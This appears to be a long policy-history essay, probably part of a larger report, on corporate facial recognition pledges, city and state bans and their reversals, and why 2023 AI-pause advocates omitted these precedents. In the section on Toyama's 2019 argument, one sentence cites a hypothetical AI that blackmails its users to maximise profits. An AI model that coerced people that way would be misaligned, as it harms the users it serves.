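Meta also considered facial recognition for its first smart glasses in 2021. Huang and Perloff reported in The Information that Zuckerberg and other executives dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical questions about privacy, but that the company had since revived it. By February 2026, Meta planned to add the feature as early as that year. Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026) describes a tool, called "Name Tag" internally, that would let wearers identify people and get information about them.

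Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) describes an internal memo in which staff expected to launch while the civil society groups likely to attack the feature "would have their resources focused on other concerns". If the memo reflects how Meta made the decision, pressure from campaigners had helped keep the feature off the market, and the company saw an opportunity to launch when that pressure weakened.

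In June 2026 WIRED found that Meta had already put unreleased face recognition code into its glasses' companion phone app, which has more than 50 million installations. Meta removed the code a day after the report, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026), and called the feature exploratory.

Meta could argue that it never went back on its 2021 decision, because that decision closed a feature of Facebook and the glasses are a different product. IBM has defended its Home Office contract in the same way. The public thought both companies had given up facial recognition, but each company treated its commitment as covering only a particular piece of software.

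### How a pledge narrows

| | June 2020 | Later wording or practice | What this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No police use of its facial recognition for a year | No face comparison by "police departments" in criminal investigations, with no end date | Other features, other purposes and possibly federal agencies |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until there is a national law | No facial recognition by or for "state or local" police; the condition is now "strong regulation" | Federal agencies; possibly an earlier end to the pledge |
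| IBM | No "general purpose" IBM software | The same phrase, still undefined | Systems built for one customer, including police |

Amazon announced its promise in a plainly worded public post that reporters repeated around the world. Its staff then wrote a narrower, more exact version into the service terms, which few people read. When journalists asked about the FBI in 2024, Amazon's spokesman quoted the narrower version and said that the company had imposed it "in June 2020". That was correct, since both versions date from that month, but it made the narrower promise sound like the original one.

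Some of this narrowing is unavoidable, because a contract needs precise terms and "police use" is too vague to enforce. San Francisco also had to narrow its ban once officials noticed that it covered their phones. But its supervisors did so by amending a public law, while Amazon and Microsoft can revise their terms at any time. These revisions do not always favour the company, as Microsoft's worldwide rule on mobile cameras shows.

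Companies attract criticism when they openly repeal a pledge, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it revised its commitment to pause. If a pledge leaves a term undefined, the company can wait for a valuable contract and then choose the meaning that permits it, without announcing a change of policy. Critics then have to argue about the meaning of the term instead of the contract.

Outsiders also have trouble finding out what the companies are doing. The public learned about Project Tyr from a federal inventory, IBM's contract from a procurement notice and Meta's code from journalists who took apart an app, rather than from audits of the pledges. WIRED could inspect Meta's software because it was on people's phones, but outsiders can't inspect Rekognition in the same way because it runs on Amazon's servers.

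The federal inventories are the best of these sources, but they have large gaps. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* explains that its entries rely on what each part of the department reports, and that officials withhold some details as sensitive to law enforcement. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* found that the FBI had started about five new projects in the past year that used suggested facial matches and other data to generate leads. All but one of the FBI's high-impact systems came from vendors it did not name, so readers cannot tell from the inventory whether Amazon is among them.

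Even buyers may not know what they have bought. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* cites a 2024 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general, in which the FBI complained that vendors can build AI into products without giving buyers the technical details needed to check it.

The pledges mainly concerned state and local police, who do not appear in the federal inventories. Amazon's terms require any law enforcement agency that uses Rekognition in criminal investigations to publish a description of how it uses facial recognition, but the agency decides what to include and need not name Amazon. Amazon told shareholders that it would suspend customers if "we determine" that they are breaking its rules, so the company judges compliance with its own moratorium.

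## City and state bans after June 2020

Congress never passed the national law that Microsoft said it was waiting for, so most new limits on police facial recognition came from cities and a few states. These laws apply to every vendor's software, and someone other than the vendor can enforce them, but some lasted less time than Amazon's moratorium.

### What the new laws prohibited

| Place | Adopted | Who could not use facial recognition | What the law left open |
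|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | June 2020 | City government | Leads from other agencies' searches |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | City agencies, and businesses in places open to the public | Uses that another law requires |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Every police officer in the state | From 2021, child sexual exploitation cases |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | City agencies, including police | Private camera networks |
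| Virginia | 2021 | Local and campus police | The State Police |
| Maine | 2021 | State, county and local government | Requests to the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau in serious criminal cases |

Boston's council voted unanimously to ban city use of facial recognition 13 days after Microsoft's pledge. Boston did not use it at the time, according to The Daily Beast's *Boston City Council Bans Government From Using Facial-Recognition Technology*, though Councillor Ricardo Arroyo said that a planned update to the city's surveillance technology might have included it. Microsoft was likewise not selling facial recognition to US police when it made its pledge.

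Portland was the only one of the six to restrict private businesses, such as shops and restaurants, and it let people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 a day. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) reports that the measure led Amazon to lobby the city for the first time, spending $12,000. The Portland Business Alliance asked for exemptions for airlines, banks, hotels, retailers, concert venues and amusement parks. Amazon's moratorium had not applied to private customers, and the lobbying suggests that these customers mattered more to Amazon commercially than the police did.

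Vermont barred police from using facial recognition, or any information obtained from it, until the legislature authorised its use. Virginia's law similarly required a further statute before local police could buy or use the software. Under the terms used here, both were moratoria with a political condition, and legislators in both states soon allowed some searches.

Maine's law is the most carefully designed of the six. It sets a formal procedure for requesting searches from other agencies, which other places left to the discretion of individual officers. Police can ask the FBI or the motor vehicle bureau for a search only if they have probable cause to believe that the unknown person in the photo committed a serious crime, and they cannot use a match alone as probable cause for an arrest.

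### Reversals in New Orleans, Virginia and California

New Orleans banned facial recognition and predictive policing software a month after local reporters found that police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. The ban lasted 19 months, until the council voted 4 to 2 on 21 July 2022 to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. Police Magazine (2022) attributes the change to a surge in violent crime. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic and business groups supported it. Security Journal Americas' *Facial recognition ban reversed by New Orleans City Council* reports that the city led the nation in murders halfway through that year, though it is unclear whether this refers to the murder rate or the number of murders.

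Supporters presented the new rules as guardrails, but before the second vote that August the council removed the strongest one, a requirement that a judge or magistrate approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that the criminal court judges objected, saying they needed to understand the technology better first. The final ordinance, which passed 6 to 0, only urged the court to agree to receive information about individual cases.

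Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and ended a year later, when a new law let local police use facial recognition for purposes that included identifying a person reasonably suspected of a crime. Supporters of the new law argued that detectives had lost a useful source of leads and that rules could deal with the risks. The law barred police from using the software to track people in public in real time and from citing a match as evidence of probable cause in a warrant application.

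The Virginia law also required software that had scored at least 98% for true positives in NIST's tests. This requirement is less strict than it sounds, because a true positive rate measures only how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Lowering the match threshold raises the rate but also produces more false matches, as in the British tests of Cognitec's software. The law did require little variation in performance between demographic groups, which addresses part of the objection.

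California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired on 1 January 2023, as the 2019 law provided, and the legislature did not extend it. The expiry made little practical difference at first because Axon, the main supplier of body cameras, was still withholding the feature. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. California police could now buy such cameras without breaking the moratorium, so the remaining restraint is mostly Axon's own.

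Supporters of loosening the restrictions mainly cited crime in New Orleans and usefulness to detectives in Virginia. Neither argument depended on new evidence that the earlier concerns about bias or surveillance had been wrong.

### Searches by other agencies

A ban on a city's police does not stop them from asking a neighbour for help, unless it says so. The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 by reading the laws and interviewing officials. In six of the cities, officials said that police could still get results from outside. The wording varied:

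- Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison in Wisconsin, and Alameda in California had written exceptions for other governments' databases or software. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, voted for his city's ban while complaining that it "does not stop facial recognition".
- Madison's police said that they could also use results from private businesses.
- Easthampton, Massachusetts, allowed results from other police agencies but not from businesses.
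- Northampton's police chief thought that her officers could use both. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the ban forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including officers' time.

San Francisco had tried to prevent this by banning the use of information from other people's searches, except where a department received it without asking. That exception became a problem in September 2020, after police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun and asked other agencies to help identify him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre that federal, state and local agencies run together, searched the photo with facial recognition software and sent back a name. Its director told The Markup that it ran such a search whenever it received an identification request. Police who sent it a photo could therefore expect a face search without asking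 for one.

The police said several officers had recognised the man before the match arrived, and promised not to use such identifications in future. EFF then asked for records about the department's dealings with the centre and received one document, an email statement to reporters. After EFF complained, the department found 20 more pages. The city's public records appeals body ruled unanimously that police had broken state and local records laws. It was hard to believe that the department had no agreements with the centre on file, since its chief chaired the centre's executive board.

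The best figures on searches outsourced by police in cities with bans come from a 2024 *Washington Post* review of records, which Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* summarises. The reporters found that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five searches, some to the fusion centre and some to police in neighbouring Daly City, and that none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had recorded 13 requests to a neighbouring department, some of which led to arrests. Austin officers emailed photos to an officer in the suburb of Leander, who ran them through Clearview AI and emailed back the results. Clearview forbids customers to share their accounts, but emailing the results evaded that rule.

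San Francisco police admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of the violations, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. Secure Justice, a non-profit group whose director had helped draft the ordinance, sued the city in July 2024, arguing that there had been more violations. KALW (2024), a local radio station, reported the group's claim that the department left some searches out of its annual reports. The group also said that police failed for four years to submit 42 required policies on their surveillance tools.

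These figures are minimum counts, because they depend on what officers recorded and what departments released. No study appears to have measured whether bans reduced total searches. Such a study would need counts from before and after each ban, including searches that neighbouring agencies ran for the city, but a city like Boston had no earlier searches to count.

A rough comparison suggests that San Francisco's ban held fairly well. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which serves fewer people than San Francisco's police, logged more than 1,000 searches in one year. San Francisco's known total is six over about five years. Even if the true figure were 20 times higher, it would be far below what an unrestricted department of that size might run. However, not every police force would have used the software as much as Washington County did. Austin's searches were few, but they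 covered far more people than mugshot searches would have, because they used Clearview.

### Live cameras in New Orleans

The most serious breach that reporters have found involved Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, which has cameras on homes, businesses and churches across New Orleans. It sent police live alerts when a camera recognised someone on a watch list. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (May 2025) reported the Washington Post's finding that police had been using information from the network to find wanted people for at least two years.

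Live recognition reverses the search described at the start of the report. The gallery is a short list of wanted people, and the face of every passer-by is a probe image, so the number of false matches grows with the size of the crowd. For example, if hypothetical cameras scanned 100,000 faces a day and wrongly matched one in a thousand, they would produce 100 false alerts a day, almost all of them about people whom police had no reason to suspect.

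Lagarde told Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) that about 200 of his roughly 5,000 cameras could recognise faces. He and a supervisor added people to the list when the authorities issued a public alert for someone wanted for a felony. He had no formal agreement with the city, and he said oversight came from the people who hosted the cameras, who could switch them off. The figures and the account of the safeguards are his own.

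The ACLU said the police had used the system secretly, without public oversight or the council's approval. Sarah Whittington of its Louisiana branch told Michigan Public (2025) that the local law allowed facial recognition but not live recognition by a third party. Lagarde says he was always open about it. Both could be right, because the non-profit could have been open about its cameras without the police telling the council.

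Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after the Post raised questions about their legality. She then asked the council to loosen the rules, and two members proposed an ordinance that would have let the system continue. Her strongest example was a jailbreak that May in which ten men escaped. She said police used facial recognition that day to identify one of them. Searching for an escaped prisoner is probably the easiest use to defend, since police already know whom they are looking for and have a good photo, so the example is a weaker argument for scanning everyone on Bourbon Street all year.

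The council postponed the proposal several times, and its sponsor, Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew it in August 2025. His campaign said the proposal needed further study, as did a new state law on federal immigration enforcement. The ordinance would have created the country's first formal city programme for watching people with facial recognition in real time, according to Bolts, a magazine about local politics. In September 2025 Lagarde said that Project NOLA was still sending matches to the Louisiana State Police and federal agencies, which the city's law does not cover.

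### The European Union's limits on live identification

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with this kind of system. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions:

1. Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people.
2. Preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
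3. Finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police need a national law that permits the use, and normally prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. New Orleans removed a similar requirement for a judge's approval in 2022.

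The exceptions are broad enough that critics can fairly describe the rule as regulation with a default ban. The rule is still much stricter than anything in American federal law. The Act does not prohibit searches of stored images, which most American bans also cover. It classes them as high-risk, with duties that apply later than the ban on live use.

The Act also forbids companies to sell, and anyone to use, software that builds facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or security cameras. This would cover a database like Clearview's. Unlike the American city bans, it applies to suppliers as well as customers.

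### The bans in 2026

In May 2024 the Security Industry Association counted 21 cities or counties in 11 states, plus Vermont, that had banned police use of facial recognition. A precise figure for 2026 depends on what counts as a ban. In October 2026 the city council of Pflugerville, Texas, unanimously passed a law that prohibits facial recognition unless the council authorises it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*. The law could work as a ban or a permit system, depending on how often the council grants authorisation. Many states have set conditions on police use instead of banning it. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) notes that several now forbid police to make an arrest based on a match alone.

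Milwaukee's police department stopped using facial recognition without a law requiring it to. In February, Jannene (2026) reported in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that the department had revealed it was still asking other agencies to run searches, although it had no formal policy on the technology. After more than three hours of public testimony, members of the city's Fire and Police Commission discussed ordering the chief to stop. The next day the department announced a voluntary moratorium. FOX6 Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned* quotes the department's statement that it would not buy the technology "at this time". The police union objected to losing a critical tool. The chief gave up a tool he believed in because a binding order was likely, and he kept the power to bring it back. The companies behind the 2020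 moratoria were in a rather similar position.

San Francisco's ban on facial recognition was still in force in October 2026, but the surveillance law around it had weakened. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police acquire surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year. In 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed removing the financial consequences for agencies that break the law, including having to pay the lawyers' fees of residents who sue successfully. EFF argued that few residents could afford to sue without recovering those fees. Dorsey said the fees encouraged baseless lawsuits.

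In October 2025, the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025) found that departments had made progress in following the ordinance, but that the ordinance did not let the city match oversight to each tool's risk. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) explained that a long bill to simplify the city's code then proposed auditing surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. Mission Local (2026) reported that several supervisors could not understand all the bill's changes, which delayed the vote by two weeks. Four supervisors voted against it in July. Legislators can still weaken a law that requires a public vote to change by passing a bill they struggle to understand.

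Police can also buy other surveillance tools. In August 2026, San Francisco police began using BriefCam, which condenses hours of video and tracks people and vehicles through it. Cybernews' *San Francisco wants to police its people with Israeli-made tech* put the cost at $198,000 for three years. The city's version has no facial recognition, but it can filter people by traits such as height or clothing. EFF's Matthew Guariglia called the contract a workaround, though it appears to comply with the city's ban, which covers only identification by face.

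Federal agencies are the largest gap in these bans, because no city can forbid a federal agent to use facial recognition. According to Biometric Update, the FBI runs its own face search, which returns a ranked list of candidates when an authorised police force submits a photo. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Customs and Border Protection agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory lists the vendor as NEC, one of the specialist companies that refused to stop selling facial recognition in 2020.

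White House rules are in theory a check on such systems. Under a 2025 memorandum, agencies had until early April 2026 to stop using high-impact AI that lacked basic safeguards. According to an outside analysis that Biometric Update cites, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact systems had completed the required steps as the deadline approached.

### Bans compared with company pledges

A ban's clearest advantage is enforcement. Secure Justice could take San Francisco to court and EFF could demand its records, while critics of Amazon's dealings with the FBI could only ask the company what it had meant. Enforcement was still slow. EFF waited a year and a half for its hearing, and the lawsuit came almost four years after the first suspicious search. But San Francisco police had to admit to specific violations of a specific rule, which Amazon has never had to do.

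Repealing a ban also takes a public vote. The New Orleans councillors who brought facial recognition back had to vote on the record, and opponents of live alerts had months to argue against the 2025 proposal before it was withdrawn. Microsoft needed no one else's approval to drop the word "national" from its description of the condition for ending its pause.

Virginia's ban lasted one year and the first New Orleans ban 19 months, while all three company pledges still exist in some form after six years. The most likely explanation is that the bans were a greater burden on police than the pledges were on the companies. Police wanted the software and could point to unsolved crimes, so they had a reason to keep pressing legislators. Amazon and Microsoft earned almost nothing from American police and had no comparable reason to reconsider their pledges. Bans on agencies that had never used the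 technology, such as Boston's, have faced much less pressure.

City bans and company moratoria also leave different gaps. Austin's ban covered every vendor but only within the city, so its officers used Leander's Clearview account. Amazon's moratorium covered its police customers everywhere, but they could go to Clearview or NEC. Austin's officers could not have used Leander's account if Clearview had made and kept a pledge like Amazon's, or if Texas had passed a statewide ban.

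None of the American bans restricted research, training or the sale of software to buyers they did not cover, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market. Vendors could keep improving their algorithms during the bans, so a police force that regains permission to use facial recognition can buy a better product than the one it gave up.

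## Facial recognition in the argument over pausing AI, 2019 to 2023

The American bans limited what local governments could use and did not restrict research. Even so, about three months after San Francisco passed the first of them, Kentaro Toyama, who studies the social effects of digital technology at the University of Michigan, presented them as a model for AI in general. In *Bring on the Technology Bans*, Toyama (2019) took the city laws and the hearings then under way in Congress as a sign of how the public might respond to later inventions, "especially those using artificial intelligence". He wanted legislators to consider bans and moratoria on other emerging technologies. Those that worried him included deepfakes, sensors in private homes and self-driving cars.

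He argued that few digital products are urgent, since nobody badly needs a parcel in an hour instead of a day, and that inventors always underestimate the harm their inventions will do. He said digital technology is also hard to take back because anyone can copy it, whereas only eight or nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because they take so many resources to build. He added that technology companies can pay lobbyists until their opponents run out of energy. He concluded that companies should have to get legal and social permission before they put a powerful product on the market.

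Toyama was too hopeful about Congress. He reported that members of both parties disagreed only about how extensive the restrictions should be, but seven years later Congress had passed none. Some cities did pass bans, but a ban on a city's own departments falls far short of the rule he wanted.

He also worried about AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals. His examples included a system that is told to maximise profits and blackmails its users, and he mentioned Universal Paperclips, a game in which an AI built to run a business destroys the universe. His 2019 argument for moratoria therefore covered both police facial recognition and runaway AI. The best-known arguments for pausing AI in 2022 and 2023 did not use police facial recognition to support their concerns about runaway AI.

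### Lists of technologies that people held back

Critics of proposals to slow AI often object that nobody ever stops a valuable technology. Supporters usually respond by listing technologies that people did stop, so these lists are the obvious place to look for mentions of facial recognition.

The most wide-ranging list of precedents is in Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law. Maas defined restraint as an indefinite decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to deploy it. He collected more than a dozen kinds of case, from Japan's 250-year ban on firearms to an early Soviet version of the internet. IBM's exit from facial recognition would fit his definition, and Microsoft's pledge arguably would too, but he included neither.

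In December 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which lists ten technologies of substantial economic value whose research or uptake was drastically slower than it could be because of concern about safety or ethics. Facial recognition is again not on the list.

The most famous text of the debate was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter, dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies and gave four examples in a footnote. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added one more example nine days later, and its policy paper *Policymaking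 in the Pause* (2023) added another three in April. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, made a longer case for an indefinite limit on the most capable systems, which governments could raise if that proved safe. Its examples are nearly the same as those in the letter.

| Text | Examples of restraint |
|---|---|
| Maas, August 2022 | Radiological and weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, and others |
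| Grace, December 2022 | Strep A vaccine trials, nuclear energy, fracking, genetic engineering, human cloning, geoengineering, and others |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, eugenics |
| FAQ on the letter, March 2023 | Early experiments with recombinant DNA |
| Policy paper, April 2023 | Biological weapons, human genetic engineering, new drugs |
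| Aguirre, February 2024 version | Human cloning, human germline engineering, eugenics, advanced biological weapons |

Facial recognition appears once in these six texts, as a source of harm in the policy paper. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to keep records of AI incidents, "such as when a facial recognition system causes the arrest of an innocent person". The institute evidently knew about the wrongful arrests but did not mention that cities and companies had responded to such fears by halting some uses or sales of the technology.

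Six texts are a small sample. The argument also went on in speeches, podcasts, forum posts and academic papers, where someone may well have drawn the comparison with facial recognition. Maas and Grace also had more cases than they published, and facial recognition could be among them. Grace credited a spreadsheet of Maas's, his essay and the language model GPT-3 for some of the inspiration, and said there were probably many other examples she had no time to review.

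The six texts are connected. Three came from the Future of Life Institute and a fourth from its director, and Grace drew on Maas's work and thanked both him and Aguirre for discussion or encouragement. The safest reading is that a few people who knew one another's work used examples from weapons and biology, not that six separate writers each considered facial recognition and rejected it.

### People who made the connection

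Two days before the date on the pause letter, EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated* (2023) reproduced part of a Reason magazine debate on whether to regulate AI. The passage cites the 2019 declaration calling for a moratorium on facial recognition for mass surveillance, which more than 110 organisations had signed by then. The declaration serves there as a precedent for regulating AI in general, and the extract does not discuss pausing the training of new models.

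Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, used facial recognition in much the same way. In an interview extract published by the institute, a reporter asked her why governments should not simply ban some kinds of AI. She gave biometric surveillance in public places as an example and said people should be able to reject a use of AI as "too harmful for the public". The reporter expected the EU to make the practice "flat-out illegal", but the AI Act allowed exceptions, so the rule was less absolute than West or the reporter had hoped. West wanted to forbid a use permanently, which is different from asking developers to stop for six months.

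The fullest comparison appeared in *Want to stop harmful tech?*, a July 2023 essay in the British magazine Prospect about refusing to build things. It begins with the American Institute of Architects, which in 2020 barred its members from designing execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement, after a campaign that had started in 2003. Opponents of the ban had argued that if humane architects refused the work, less humane ones would do it. Brad Smith of Microsoft made the same argument in June 2020 when he warned responsible companies against ceding the facial recognition market.

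More than 20 American cities and states had banned or restricted police use of facial recognition, though some had reversed their decisions. One response was to make the software more accurate and less biased. One essayist replied that a better-designed injustice is still an injustice, and that people who improve it help to keep it going. The essayist thought refusal might be better, at least where surveillance punishes poor people more than rich ones.

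The same essay is scornful about the pause letter. The essayist thought six months was far too short for a supposed threat to humanity's existence, given how slowly governments had dealt with climate change, and suspected that some of the warnings were marketing. The one writer who discussed the facial recognition bans alongside the letter therefore used them to argue against it, as an example of what people can do about harm that is already happening.

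The Prospect essay explains well why someone might refuse to build a product, but it doesn't settle what happens after they refuse. The architects' rule took 17 years to win and binds only members of one association. NEC and Clearview kept selling to police after IBM and Amazon stopped, and anyone who uses the essay as a guide to AI policy has to decide whether that matters. It may not matter to a person who simply doesn't want to take part, but it matters a great deal to a city trying to reduce the number of face searches.

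### Rotenberg's signature and Gebru's objection

Marc Rotenberg, who had presented the 2019 declaration in Albania as president of EPIC, signed the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute listed him among the letter's prominent signatories as president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another research and campaign group. That same week, the center asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models, so he was seeking a binding halt as well as a voluntary one.

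The declaration and the letter both ask for a suspension so that people can write rules before work resumes. There is no evidence that one inspired the other. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several non-profit groups, which it did not name, and other signatories saw the letter only when asked to sign. Rotenberg may have been consulted or may just have received an email. The declaration is not among the precedents in the letter's footnote.

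The first footnote of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was also one of the two researchers behind the *Gender Shades* audit. On 31 March 2023, Gebru and her three co-authors published a statement objecting to the institute's use of their work.

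Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the pause letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention to imaginary risks and away from what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale, spreading synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed these priorities on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

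In June 2020 Gebru had told the New York Times that police use of facial recognition should be banned for the time being, so she disagreed with the letter about what to stop and why. In the police case she could point to a group of people, a measured error and an agency with the power to arrest. The letter called for a halt to a kind of training run because of what a future model might do, and the four doubted that this was the right thing to fear.

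The Future of Life Institute replied to such criticism on the same day as their statement. It said that bias, misinformation and other present harms were also deeply concerning, and that it had supported work on them, including the EU's AI Act. That is a reasonable defence of the institute's record, but the letter would have been harder to dismiss as science fiction if one of its examples had been a form of AI that people had already restricted.

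### Why pause advocates may have left it out

Nobody who compiled these lists gave a reason for the omission, so any explanation is partly a guess, though some fit the texts better than others.

The letter's examples are mostly things that scientists refrained from doing at all. Human cloning, for example, is not available from a less scrupulous supplier. The FAQ's single precedent is similar. In the 1970s scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. At the 1975 Asilomar conference they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to do the rest safely, and biotechnology then flourished. This was the right kind of precedent because the letter asked for a halt to training. In 2020 Amazon and Microsoft declined to sell to one class of customer but kept improving their software. IBM said that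 it had stopped research, but few people noticed, and others continued to develop the technology.

Asilomar ended better than the facial recognition moratoria. The Future of Life Institute promised that a pause would lead to a long "AI summer" in which society could enjoy the technology safely. By March 2023, no federal law had followed Amazon's moratorium, and Virginia and New Orleans had already reversed their bans. Someone who knew this record well might have decided that it would be more useful to opponents of a pause.

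The difference between sale and invention explains less well why Grace's list omits facial recognition. She counted slow uptake as well as slow research, so her list includes nuclear energy and fracking even though both are in wide use. But the slowdown had to be drastic, and facial recognition probably did not meet that test. Police elsewhere kept using the software, and nobody has shown that the bans reduced the total number of searches.

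Grace could have used the facial recognition case in a different part of her essay, where she argued that people often coordinate without signing anything. Almost nobody eats sand, because it is not in anyone's interest, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. In other cases, people coordinate because they fear public disapproval. In June 2020, amid strong public disapproval, three rival companies changed their public positions on facial recognition within four days, with no sign of an agreement between them. That is a closer parallel to AI companies than Victorian dress is, even if the three gave up little.

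Maas argued that the record understates how often restraint happens because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned. That can't explain why facial recognition was missing, because newspapers around the world covered the bans and pledges. His account of why restraint succeeds is more relevant. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he named some features of technologies that states or firms had given up on their own: a long and uncertain route to any payoff, no profitable uses along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. He thought these were weak or absent in AI. Facial recognition had only the public aversion. It was already on sale, dozens of companies made it, and a sheriff could start using it within days. This makes it a harder test of restraint than nuclear-powered aircraft, and a more useful one for anybody interested in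 AI.

Gebru's statement suggests a simpler explanation, that one side cared about present harms and the other about future ones. This is partly true. The letter described its examples as technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects on society", whereas a wrongful arrest in Detroit was a catastrophe for one man. But the people who wanted bans also feared that governments would use the software to track everybody, and Aguirre listed mass surveillance among the dangers of much more capable AI. Some cities had acted on this shared fear, and Aguirre could fairly have cited them as a precedent for his argument.

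The two sides had some contact as well. *Don't Look Up!* (Jones, 2023), a Future of Life Institute newsletter with 27,000 subscribers, covered AI Now's annual report alongside an item on the scientist Matthew Meselson's part in banning biological weapons. Another of its newsletters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), presented the letter alongside two appeals that scientists made in 1945 about the use of the atomic bomb. The institute's staff knew about both traditions but took their historical parallels from physics and biology. Habit seems a more likely reason than ignorance. People also copy such lists of parallels, and Aguirre's is nearly the same as the letter's.

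The best single reason for the letter to omit the moratoria is probably that they halted sales, while the letter called for a halt to research. That difference doesn't excuse leaving them out of the wider debate, in which developers were also arguing about when to release a model and to whom.

### Rivals and China

The most common objection to the letter was that others would keep developing AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April 2023 that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything and questioned whether every country would agree to stop. Grace had already reported a version of this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which pressure for caution would mostly slow the United States and, within the industry, discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones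 would reach advanced AI first.

The second half of Alexander's argument closely resembles what Smith said about facial recognition in 2020. Smith concluded that a national law should bind every company, whereas people who raised the objection in 2023 often treated it as a reason not to pause at all. The letter took Smith's point into account by calling for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The 2020 pledges had none of these features.

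Grace's answer to the objection was that it assumes the wrong game. She imagined two players who can each build a weapon at a cost of one unit. If only one builds, that player takes ten units from the other. In this arms race each should build whatever the other does. She then added a chance that any building at all destroys everything, which costs both players ten units. With that chance at 50%, the expected results for one player are:

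| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Do not build | −10 | 0 |

The best choice is now to copy the rival, since building loses less if the rival builds and holding back is better if the rival holds back. With her numbers, this holds while the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Building is better below that range and worse above it, whatever the rival does.

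Grace said she made up the numbers, and the result is sensitive to them. She cited a survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, which in this version of the game would mean a plain arms race. But the loss from extinction should surely be more than ten times the loss from building the weapon. If it were 100 units, a player would no longer gain by being the only one to build once the chance of disaster passed about 8%. So the case against racing depends heavily on how bad the players think the worst outcome would be, and on whether both believe it could happen.

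Police facial recognition had no such shared disaster. When the software contributed to a wrongful arrest, it harmed the person arrested but usually not the vendor, so a vendor lost nothing by selling while its rivals held back. Ayonix and NEC said they would continue, as the arms race version predicts. Smith's warning was therefore stronger in his own market than the same objection is against pausing frontier AI, if AI developers accept that they are in danger too. Developers who think the danger is exaggerated are in much the same position as Ayonix.

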